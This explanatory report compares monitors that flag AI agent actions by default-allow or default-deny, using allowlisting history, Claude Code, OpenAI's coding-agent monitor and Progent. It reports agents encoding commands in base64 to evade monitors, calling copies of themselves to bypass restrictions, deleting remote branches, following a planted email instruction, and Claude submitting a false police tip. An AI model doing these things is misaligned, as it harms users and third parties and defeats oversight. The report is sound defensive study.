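# Should Monitors of AI Agent Actions Flag Whatever They Do Not Recognize as Benign?

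## What a monitor does with an action it does not recognize

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. A user states a goal, the model picks a step, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. An agent action is any step that affects the agent's environment. Most actions are tool calls, such as shell commands, file edits or web requests.

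Some of these actions do harm. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the safeguards in its coding agent, distinguishes four causes. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user would approve. It may honestly misjudge what a command will affect. Instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page may hijack it, or the underlying model may pursue a goal of its own. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a hijacked agent needs tool calls to get anything done, which makes the log of those calls an obvious thing to monitor. The same is true of an agent that does harm for any of the other three reasons.

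A monitor is a program, model or person that examines an agent's actions and decides which to flag as needing attention. Such monitors are already in use in products. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic began in August 2026 to use an automated monitor by default, instead of the user's own approvals, in new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test file, edits the function under test and runs the test suite. The suite stops because a library is missing, so the agent installs a package that does not appear in the project's manifest, the file that lists the outside code the project uses. The test still fails. The agent uploads the error log to a public text-sharing site to link to it in a bug report, then deletes an old-looking branch (a separate line of work) from the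 team's shared server.

The last two steps closely resemble real cases. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent set about deleting remote branches, although the user may have meant only local ones. In another case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the monitor stopped it.

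### Three groups of actions, two defaults

A monitor can work from a description of harm, a description of benign behavior, or both. An action is unrecognized if it matches none of the descriptions the monitor has. If the monitor has no description of benign behavior, every action that doesn't match its description of harm is unrecognized.

A default-allow monitor flags all actions that match known harm and no others. A default-deny monitor flags every action except those it recognizes as benign. As long as no action both matches known harm and is recognized as benign, both monitors flag the known harms and neither flags the actions recognized as benign, so they can disagree only on actions that fall in neither group.

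To get verdicts for the failing test, suppose the description of harm covers deleting remote branches and sending passwords or access keys to outside servers. The description of benign behavior covers reading and editing files inside the project, running its test command, and installing packages declared in its manifest.

| Action | Group | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the test file | Recognized as benign | No flag | No flag |
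| Edits the function | Recognized as benign | No flag | No flag |
| Runs the tests | Recognized as benign | No flag | No flag |
| Installs an undeclared package | Unrecognized | No flag | Flag |
| Uploads the log to a public site | Unrecognized | No flag | Flag |
| Deletes a remote branch | Matches known harm | Flag | Flag |

The package might be the library the project needs, or it might be malware with a name one letter away from a popular library's. The log might contain forty lines of harmless error messages, or it might contain customer records. Neither description is enough to decide these cases, so the monitor applies its default.

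Much of this sorting follows rules that Anthropic ships. The software developer Willison (2026) printed a selection of them in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The rules block deleting remote branches and allow installing declared dependencies. The allow rule explicitly excludes packages whose names the agent chose itself, because of the risk of lookalike and tampered packages.

Anthropic's rules about the log, however, are stricter than the invented ones above. Anthropic treats public text-sharing services as outside the user's trusted environment until the user names one, and regards any unlisted destination as a possible leak. Although this rule is part of a description of harm, it works as default-deny for destinations, because it counts any place outside an approved list as harmful. A monitor can therefore be default-allow about commands and default-deny about where data goes, so either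 label is useful only if it specifies which part of the action it covers.

In practice, descriptions of benign and harmful actions also overlap. For example, installing a declared package means downloading and running outside code, which a broadly worded block rule would cover. Anthropic handles such cases with exceptions for benign actions that technically match a block rule. A monitor needs some order of precedence like this to put each action in only one group.

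Claude Code happens to offer both defaults, along with two ways of passing the decision to someone else. Users choose among them by setting what Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls a permission mode:

- In "dontAsk" mode the software refuses every call that would otherwise need the user's approval. Reading the test file works. Editing the function and running the tests work only if someone has written a rule that permits them. This is default-deny.
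- In "bypassPermissions" mode, rules that forbid particular actions still hold, and nearly everything else runs at once. This is default-allow. With a rule against deleting remote branches, the package and the log would still go through.
- In "Manual" mode the software puts most edits, shell commands and network requests that no rule covers to the user.
- In "auto" mode it puts what remains, after the rules have applied and after it has let through reads and edits inside the project, to a second language model.

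A monitor that hands unrecognized actions to a person or a model still needs a default for the cases that reviewer cannot decide. In Anthropic's auto mode, the default leans toward refusal. Anthropic instructs the reviewing model to err on the side of blocking in its quick first pass, and the software denies an action when a check on the company's servers returns no verdict.

### What follows a flag

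A flag is a judgment about an action, and deciding how to respond is a separate step. The software may log the action, send it to a reviewer, or block it before it runs. A default-deny monitor, despite its name, need not block anything. It could flag the undeclared package, let the installation proceed, and leave a note for someone to read later.

A monitor's options depend on when it sees the action. One that reads the record of a finished session can prompt an investigation but cannot stop the branch from being deleted. A monitor can block an action only if it sits between the agent and its tools and sees each call before it executes.

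Recent designs that check an action before it runs respond in different ways. *Agentao* (2026) combines judgment and response in one function, which takes the tool, its arguments, the session's current state and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". *Sapien* (2026) is default-deny. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for that one task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and only calls that the policy allows can run. A refusal goes back to the agent, which can correct itself. *Sapien* does not notify the user, to avoid shifting the work of enforcement onto people.

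The response can also depend on which rule the action broke. *RATION* (2026) blocks any call that violates an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the permitted list. If a call would only push the agent past a threshold of expected activity, the system holds it back while prompting the agent to reconsider. The system then raises the threshold by 50% so that the same level of activity does not keep interrupting the work.

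These differences matter for comparing the two defaults because they determine how much disruption a mistaken flag causes. If the software blocks the package and the agent finds another way to fix the test, the mistake causes only a retry, which is much less disruptive than waking an engineer. After presenting the error rates, this report discusses which response suits which unrecognized action.

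### Where the two defaults come from

The case for default-deny is half a century older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computer systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", was to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They traced the idea to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

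They argued that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and that for those a refusal is the safer outcome. They also argued that an error in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about prohibitions applies fully to monitors, since a missing block rule produces no alarm and no complaint. Their point about permissions applies less well. They could count on a person at a terminal who wanted the file and would complain if refused. An agent that is refused may just try something else, and a mistaken flag in a log that nobody reads is about as likely to go unnoticed as a missed attack. Their argument is therefore strongest where a flag blocks the action and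 a human feels the consequences. They thought their principles worked best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

Intrusion detection, the practice of watching computers and networks for break-ins, has the same two approaches under other names. In misuse detection, which corresponds to default-allow, analysts describe attacks and treat all other activity as normal. At first, a security officer searched system records by hand for signs such as failed attempts to log in as administrator, and programs later took over the search. Anomaly detection, which corresponds to default-deny, starts from a description of normal activity and treats departures from it as suspect. The two methods also fail in the same ways as those defaults, since misuse detection misses attacks that nobody has yet described and anomaly detection raises alarms over legitimate activity that is new.

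### Counting the errors

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, though some studies count sessions instead of actions. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

The counts below are invented to show how the quantities are related. Of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 1%.

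| Group | Harmful | Benign | Who flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches known harm | 50 | 10 | Both monitors |
| Unrecognized | 40 | 900 | Default-deny only |
| Recognized as benign | 10 | 8,990 | Neither monitor |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | |

From these counts the two monitors score as follows.

| Measure | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
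| False-positive rate | 10 of 9,900 (0.1%) | 910 of 9,900 (9.2%) |
| Precision | 50 of 60 (83%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

Default-deny catches 40 more harmful actions and raises 900 more false alarms, or 22.5 false alarms for each extra catch. About 4% of the unrecognized actions are harmful, compared with 1% of all actions, so in this example being unrecognized is weak evidence that an action is harmful.

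Both monitors miss ten harmful actions because those actions match the description of benign behavior. This could happen with the failing test, because running the test suite is on the benign list and executes whatever code the agent has just written.

Precision depends on the base rate of harm as well as on recall and the false-positive rate. Anthropic measured its monitor's false-positive rate on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and its misses on two separate collections, one of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped and one of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. This is a reasonable way to estimate both rates, but it doesn't provide the base rate, because the number of harmful actions in the collections reflects how many examples the company gathered, not how often harm occurs. The rarer the harm, the lower the precision, which is why Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate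 Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

Default-deny's low precision in the table comes almost entirely from the 900 benign actions that the monitor failed to recognize. Suppose a better description of benign behavior covered 800 of them without covering any harmful ones. Recall would stay at 90%, the false-positive rate would drop to 1.1%, and precision would rise from 9% to 45%. How well default-deny works therefore depends on how well the monitor recognizes benign behavior. Designers have tried three ways to recognize it: a written list of what is permitted, a profile learned from past behavior, and a judgment of what the user authorized.

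## Flagging actions that match known harm

A default-allow monitor needs no description of benign behavior. Its verdicts depend entirely on the description of harm and the method used to match actions to it.

### From a described harm to a flag

Flagging known harm starts with a person who has a particular harm in mind, often because it has just happened. Suppose the team whose agent deleted a branch decides that agents must never again delete branches from the shared server. Someone then has to turn that decision into a test that software can apply to an action.

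The oldest kind of test is a signature, a pattern that the monitor compares with the text of each action. The team might flag every shell command in which `--delete` follows `git push`, which deletes a remote branch in Git, the version-control program most developers use. The comparison takes almost no time and always gives the same answer for the same text. But the signature misses `git push origin :old-feature`, which deletes a remote branch by putting a colon before its name. It also misses a script that contains the forbidden command if the monitor sees only the line that starts the script. And it wrongly flags a harmless command that writes a sentence about `git push --delete` into a help file.

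A rule can test what an action does instead of the text of the command. The software first translates each call into an operation and a target, such as "delete branch" and "shared server", and the rule tests those. The rule can also include other conditions, for example that the branch existed before the session began. Both spellings of the Git command then match, if someone has written a translation that covers both. Deleting the branch through the hosting company's web interface requires another translation.

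The team can also describe the harm in plain English in the prompt of a model judge, a language model that reads the action in context and gives a verdict. Anthropic writes the block rules of Claude Code's auto mode this way. A model judge may well recognize the colon, the script and the web request as the same act. However, it is slower and more expensive than matching a pattern, and it can give different verdicts on the same action.

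Whichever form the description takes, an action that doesn't match it passes without a flag. The monitor therefore treats a command nobody has seen before the same as a file read that agents perform thousands of times a day.

Companies with a lot of material to check combine these forms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like four already known, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

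A first stage that takes little compute makes a search of that size practical, but the model never reviews what the first stage leaves out. A search can also miss material that was left out before matching began. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because Anthropic had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it.

### What the design does well

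Each flag comes from a particular description of harm, so a reviewer can see why the action was flagged. In Snort, a widely used program that checks network traffic for attacks, each rule includes a short message about what it detects, often with a reference to a published vulnerability. A reviewer who receives the alert "deletes a remote branch" knows what to check, and can ask for a change to the rule if it keeps matching the wrong things. If the alert were only "unrecognized action", the reviewer would first have to work out what the action was for.

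A monitor that flags only known harm does not delay actions that are new but benign. In the failing-test example, the undeclared package installs at once, so nobody loses time if it is the library the project needs. When the team gives its agent a new tool, the agent can use it from the first day. But nobody has yet described the harm that the new tool can do, so the monitor may miss it.

Narrow descriptions match few actions, so they also tend to produce few alerts, but those alerts are not necessarily accurate. Tjhai and colleagues reported in 2008 that when Snort monitored a university's web server, 96% of its alerts were false.

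### Attacks newer than the rules

A default-allow monitor may catch some new kinds of harm, because a description may cover more than its author had in mind. Researchers can measure how much more by testing an old set of descriptions on harm that appeared later.

In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) ran 356 severe attacks against a copy of Snort that used an old official rule set. The rules predated 183 of the attacks and should in theory have covered the other 173. Snort detected a mean of 17% of the newer attacks and 54% of the known ones. After considering how Snort had caught the newer attacks, how prone the responsible rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%.

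The 17% shows that signatures can catch some new attacks, contrary to a common claim. *Zero day attack protection*, a message to Snort's mailing list by Esler (2013), describes one way this can happen. Esler worked at Sourcefire, the company that then developed Snort. He wrote that its rule writers "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered a vulnerability they had just come across, so they only updated the rule's reference. He gave no counts, and a developer has some reason to remember the successes.

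The 54% is a bigger problem for the design, because nearly half of the attacks that the rules were supposed to cover still got through. Listing a harm therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules will match it, a problem that the team with the colon in its Git command later ran into.

Neither number carries over directly to AI agents. An attack on a network service has to exploit a specific flaw, so attacks on the same flaw are likely to share features that a rule can match, but an agent's harmful actions may have nothing in common beyond the harm they cause.

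### A model judge over tens of millions of runs

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor is a model that looks for signs of misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the agent's users and developers intended. It passes a run if it finds no such signs. At the time, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models, as the monitor.

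The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It covers 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mostly from custom or local setups. The monitor examines actions only after the agent has taken them, but OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

Each alert has a severity level. OpenAI reserves the highest for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent deliberately works toward a hidden goal. According to IT Brief Australia, no real conversation reached that level in five months and tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's own staff were testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read them all. If each conversation was one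 run, at most one run in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert.

Some of the behavior OpenAI found would have been hard to catch by matching text patterns. To get around monitors, agents had encoded commands in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Others had called copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, or had tried to upload files to the public internet. After hundreds of identical messages asking for the time, one agent replied with instructions to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. An OpenAI researcher thought it was probably repeating material from its training to resist planted instructions of this kind.

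There is less evidence about what the monitor missed. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found incidents that they hadn't. But misconduct that a busy programmer notices is probably easy for the monitor to notice too, so it could match every employee report and still have low recall on less conspicuous misconduct. The top level may likewise be empty because the monitor failed to recognize scheming, rather than because there was none.

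OpenAI's researcher partly answered this by arguing that current models seem unable to control their chain of thought very well, so an agent planning to evade the monitor would probably reveal the plan in its reasoning. This is a good reason to expect decent recall on deliberate evasion, but it is much less reassuring about harm that the agent doesn't regard as harm, since there would be no plan to find.

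### A false tip to the police

Such conduct may have occurred in one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

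Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or submit "anything destructive". Suppose a default-allow monitor had used the same list as its description of harm. The agent didn't log in, create an account or buy anything, and it left the contact fields blank, so it entered no personal data. Only "destructive" could apply, and that word fits a wiped database better than a tip about an invented sighting. A monitor that read the list strictly would have let the tip through. Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions."

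The tip generated an email that went to the police department's spam folder, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic didn't know about the tip until September 28, 72 days later. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found it in a review of old test transcripts, which had started with cybersecurity tests and left the supposedly lower-risk ones until last. The police learned of it on October 7 or 8, depending on the account, and called the delay "unacceptable." Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that an error in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed in this way.

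Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's report at length but does not identify any monitor that was examining the run in July, so the tip should not be counted as a recorded miss by a default-allow monitor. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not show whether a monitor missed the run either. The search found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, but Anthropic considers the conduct in its October report significantly less severe than those, so the result would have been the same whether or not the search included this run. Anthropic's explanation is about the agent, which "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", and the company adds that its view may change with further analysis.

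A default-deny monitor might not have done better. The agent's task was to act on web pages, which often involves submitting forms. If the description of benign behavior had included form submissions, the monitor would have let the tip through, and if it had excluded them, the monitor would have flagged the tip along with every search and newsletter sign-up.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the company told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown reports that Claude several times submitted the form by mistake because it expected a further confirmation page. A one-line rule against submitting forms would have caught all of those errors, because any submission was wrong in that test. On the police page, by contrast, the problem was what the agent had typed.

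### Whether a model judge sees past its list

A defender of default-allow can reply that gaps in a list matter much less when a language model applies it. A model can use general knowledge, such as that people shouldn't invent witness statements, so it could flag the homicide tip under a category as loose as "actions that could harm third parties", without a rule about such tips. Signatures lack that knowledge, so Holm's 17% should not be taken as a ceiling for model judges.

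This is plausible, and OpenAI's results give it some support. The monitor found incidents that employees had not reported, and probably no one would have written a rule in advance for an agent that answers a question about the time with advice to delete login keys. But catching a strange incident is evidence of generalization only if the incident fell outside the monitor's categories. OpenAI's broad category of misalignment could cover nearly anything, and a count of alerts doesn't show which harms the monitor's designers expected.

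Anthropic's evidence is limited in a different way, because it covers only known cases. By the time it published its October report, the company had built tooling that, in tests, blocked every case described there. That is better than Snort's 54% on known attacks, but it doesn't show how the tooling would handle harmful actions nobody has thought of. Anthropic seems to recognize this limitation, since it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these."

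There is also reason to doubt that general knowledge will be enough. The agent that wrote the tip was a language model and presumably knew as much about police and witnesses as a judge of similar ability would, yet it submitted the form. If it mistook its own words for sample content, a judge reading the same run might make the same mistake. However, OpenAI's researcher described the main type of misalignment there as an obsession with completing the task, and a judge may be free of that pressure because it only has to assess someone else's action. The researcher accepted that using a model to monitor models of the same kind is a concern, and said that OpenAI uses several monitors on each run, including older models.

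Holm's method would suit this question. Researchers would fix a judge's categories, wait for agents to cause kinds of harm that the categories don't mention, and measure how much of that harm the judge flags. They would also have to measure the same judge's false-positive rate, because a loose category can raise recall by flagging more of everything. A loose enough category also changes the design. A judge told to flag whatever the user would not have wanted has to infer what the user did want, so it is using a description of permitted behavior.

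## Lists of permitted actions, from application allowlisting to agents

The simplest description of permitted behavior is a list. Long before AI agents, administrators used lists to decide which programs could run on an organization's computers, a practice now called application allowlisting or application control. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts this practice with antivirus software. For programs, antivirus software is default-allow and an allowlist is default-deny.

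### How an allowlist recognizes a program

Windows has its own allowlisting feature, App Control for Business (formerly Windows Defender Application Control). Before a program runs, Windows compares its file with the administrator's rules. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, Windows applies the rules that forbid programs first, then the rules that permit them. If no rule matches, Windows can make two more checks, each of which is optional for administrators. It checks whether a trusted installation tool put the file on the machine, and then whether Microsoft's reputation service rates the file as good. Windows blocks any file that no rule or check has approved.

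The most exact way for a rule to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The hash stops matching if an attacker alters the file, but it also stops matching after a legitimate update, so someone has to add a new hash every time the program changes. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that someone also has to remove the hashes of old versions with known vulnerabilities, because otherwise those versions can still run.

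Publisher rules use the digital signature that a software company attaches to its files. They usually keep working after an update, because the new version carries the same company's signature, but they don't cover the many programs that have no signature. A rule that names only the publisher also permits everything the company signs, including old versions with known flaws. Microsoft lets administrators add a file name and a minimum version to the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the Australian government's cyber security agency, accepts publisher rules only if they also name the product. Its guidance dates from 2011 and was updated in 2023.

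Path rules permit whatever is in a particular folder. They need the least upkeep, but anyone who can write to the folder can put a program there and run it. By default, Windows therefore does not apply a path rule if anyone other than an administrator can write to the folder. Wildcards add to the risk. For example, one pattern in Microsoft's documentation matches both a file in a Windows system folder and a file in a folder called "Malware" among a user's downloads.

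| Identifier | Does the rule survive an update? | What else can run under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Nothing |
| Publisher | Usually | Anything else the company signs, unless the rule adds a product or version |
| Path | Yes, if the file stays in place | Anything that someone manages to put in the folder |

File names are weaker than all of these, because an attacker can give a malicious file any name. ASD does not accept them as a method of application control.

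Administrators usually mix the methods. Microsoft describes a department whose servers run signed software from a few suppliers and one unsigned program that the department wrote itself. The department permits the suppliers' software by publisher and its own program by hash. It doesn't need to change the rules when suppliers update their software, and it adds a hash only when it updates its own program, which happens rarely. ASD's *Windows Defender application control*, part of a reference design for government systems, combines publisher and path rules.

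### Recording before refusing

Sedgewick and colleagues describe two ways to make an initial list. An organization can get information about good programs from a vendor, or it can scan a freshly installed machine and approve what is there. The machine has to be clean, because if people have already used it, the organization may approve malware along with everything else.

Either list will leave out programs that employees need, so administrators first run it in audit mode. In this mode, Windows lets every program start but records those that the rules would have stopped. Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control* gives an example audit that finds two file-transfer programs, a media player and a tool for logging in to remote machines. An administrator reviews each program and adds a rule to allow it if the organization wants it. The administrator repeats this process until the recorded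 events match what the rules are expected to stop, and then switches to enforcement. Sedgewick and colleagues advise starting enforcement on a small number of machines.

Audit mode is a default-deny monitor that flags programs missing from the list without blocking them. It is an easy way to find out how many false alarms a list would cause, but only for the work people do during the audit. A program that the accounts department opens once a year will probably be missing from the list when enforcement begins.

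After that, most of the work comes from updates. If an organization installs security patches quickly, the patched program may look unknown and fail to start. Many products reduce this problem by letting the administrator name trusted updaters, and whatever these install goes onto the list automatically. But an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can then add any program to the list. Sedgewick and colleagues warn about this risk, and also that trusting too few updaters leads to operational problems.

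Employees must also be able to get help when the allowlist blocks a program they need. Microsoft tells organizations to decide in advance what support they will offer for blocked applications and how they will add new rules. ASD says organizations should check the whole rule set at least once a year.

### Evidence on benefit, cost and adoption

ASD calls application control one of the most effective strategies for securing systems. Sedgewick and colleagues write that it can be "significantly more effective" than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware. These are the judgments of experienced practitioners, and neither publication includes a controlled measurement to support them, such as a comparison of infections on similar machines with and without an allowlist.

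The reasoning behind allowlists is good. An allowlist can stop new malware before anyone has described it, because the malware is not on the list. Snort's old rules, by contrast, caught only a small share of the newer attacks in Holm's test. But this reasoning covers only attacks that need to run a new program, and it gives no estimate of how often an allowlist blocks something legitimate.

There is also more advice than data on cost. Sedgewick and colleagues say that organizations will need dedicated staff to maintain an allowlist, much as they do for antivirus or intrusion detection. They add that a solution that needs more maintenance may still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents more incidents, but they give no figures.

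They strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk systems where security matters more than unrestricted functionality, and consider them generally infeasible on computers that nobody manages centrally. For ordinary office machines, they recommend a risk assessment. Allowlists are easy to use on machines with a fixed job, such as a public kiosk that only runs a web browser, but hard to use on phones, because people constantly install new apps. On industrial control systems, wrongly blocking a program could interrupt a process that has to keep running, but the machines run so few programs that the list is short.

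Australia publishes figures on the adoption of application control, one of eight basic security strategies that its government promotes as the Essential Eight. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) grades organizations on each strategy from level 0 to level 3. For application control, level 1 covers workstations. Level 2 adds internet-facing servers, a yearly check of the rules, and Microsoft's list of programs to block. Level 3 adds the remaining servers and restrictions on drivers, the software that operates hardware.

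ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports the share of federal government bodies at level 2 or higher, based on a survey that 94% of them answered.

| Financial year | Application control | All eight strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

Since July 2022 the government has required its noncorporate bodies, such as departments, to reach level 2, and it only encourages the others to do so. Noncorporate bodies made up 101 of the 180 respondents in 2025. Slightly fewer than half of all respondents that year had reached level 2 for application control, which ranked sixth of the eight strategies. However, 59% of respondents said outdated technology had hindered their work on the Essential Eight as a whole, so some of the difficulty is not specific to allowlists.

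In November 2023 ASD moved Microsoft's blocklist from level 3 to level 2 because attackers were increasingly misusing legitimate programs already on their targets' computers. Organizations that had not applied the blocklist no longer qualified for level 2, so the drop in 2023–24 doesn't mean that a fifth of these bodies gave up on allowlisting.

### When a permitted program can do almost anything

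An allowlist controls whether a program may start, not what it does afterward. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker*, about an older Windows allowlisting tool, states this limit. This hardly matters for a calculator, which can do very little.

It matters a great deal for an interpreter, a program that reads text as instructions and carries them out. Python is an interpreter, and so is the shell in which people type commands. The instructions are not part of the interpreter's file, so the file's hash and signature are the same whether the interpreter is sorting a spreadsheet or deleting one. An administrator who permits Python without restricting its scripts has, in effect, permitted every program that anyone can write in Python. Some system tools that come with Windows can carry out a similarly wide range of actions. Security specialists say that attackers who use such tools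 instead of bringing their own malware are "living off the land."

Microsoft publishes block rules to accompany its customers' allowlists. They cover legitimate programs that attackers could use to get around an allowlist, and Microsoft recommends blocking these programs unless the business absolutely needs them. Sometimes only an older version has the problem, so administrators can keep the current one. In 2019 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to test these rules and apply them to programs they did not use.

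Many organizations permit everything that Microsoft signs, which includes several of the programs Microsoft recommends blocking. The block rules work only because Windows checks them before the allow rules.

In practice, a default-deny list contains a smaller default-allow monitor. The list blocks any program that isn't on it, whether or not anyone has found that program dangerous. Protection from a program on the list still depends on someone having discovered the problem and written a rule, as it does with Snort.

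Administrators can list individual scripts as well as interpreters. Windows can enforce such a list for several scripting languages, but only if the interpreter supports it. AppLocker cannot control macros (small programs inside Office documents), which the Essential Eight cover under a separate strategy. Some other products can only permit or block a whole scripting language, and blocking one generally means blocking its interpreter.

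None of these remedies suits a coding agent well. A company can remove scripting tools from a receptionist's computer and the receptionist may not notice, but a coding agent would lose most of its usefulness without a shell. Administrators also can't approve its scripts in advance, because it often writes them moments before running them. They can confine the weakness to a few tools on an office computer, but it affects much of what a coding agent does.

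### What a list for an agent can contain

The most direct equivalent of an application allowlist is a list of tools. If an agent answers questions about deliveries and has one tool to look up parcels and one to send replies, a two-line list covers everything it needs. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of tools that it treats as safe. An agent with a few specialized tools is like the kiosk, so default-deny should cause few false alarms.

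However, a tool's name may reveal little about what a particular call will do. An agent can use the same tool to send a customer an email they asked for or to send the customer database to a stranger. A list can therefore also restrict a call's arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as the recipient of an email.

An allowlist can also restrict network destinations and set the boundaries of a sandbox, an environment that limits which files a program may change and whether it may reach the network. A sandbox applies its limits to what a program tries to do while it runs, so it can stop a script from changing a protected file even if the monitor never examined the script.

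### Progent: rules about tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most detailed rule languages for agents. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. It also specifies whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or sends the agent a message explaining the problem. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid its use. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

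In their main example, a user asks an agent to follow whatever instructions are in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". At first the policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model therefore proposes a policy that also permits reading emails, looking up the account name and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.

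One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent follows it and tries to send the email. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and tells the agent to continue with the original task. The agent then posts the summary.

The attacker's text might also fool the model that writes the policy, so Progent compares the old and new policies mathematically. Let *A(P)* be the set of all calls that a policy *P* permits. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that the new policy permits nothing that the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion. Progent distinguishes the two with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver searches for a call that *P′* permits and *P* does not. If there is none, Progent applies the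 change immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Without approval, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow, however badly the language model behaves. Only 6% of policy changes in one benchmark were expansions, so a human approver would have had few decisions to make.

Those few decisions are the hard ones, though. In the example, the legitimate request to use Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both arrived in emails. The solver can determine that each would enlarge the policy, but not which one the user would want, so the approver has to decide.

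Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions for agents to find. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

For these tests, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This makes the results more impressive in one respect, but it also means the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. The protection came from the sensible rules a language model wrote. Most of it came from the initial policy, which was based on the user's request and written before the agent had read anything an attacker could have touched. With that policy alone, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell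 to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Comparing Progent with a simpler defense shows why it helps to restrict a tool's arguments. In the simpler defense, a language model selected the tools the task needed and removed the rest. This defense stopped fewer attacks than Progent and left more of the agent's legitimate tasks unfinished. It could not restrict arguments, so it could only permit a tool completely or remove it.

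These scores differ from recall and false-positive rates because an attack can fail when the agent ignores it, and a task can succeed despite several mistaken refusals. The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. They exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as tricking a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

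*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier version of Progent, warned that the system's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warned that malicious text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. In the revised version, the mechanism cannot loosen the rules without approval, but a careless approver can still let such a change through.

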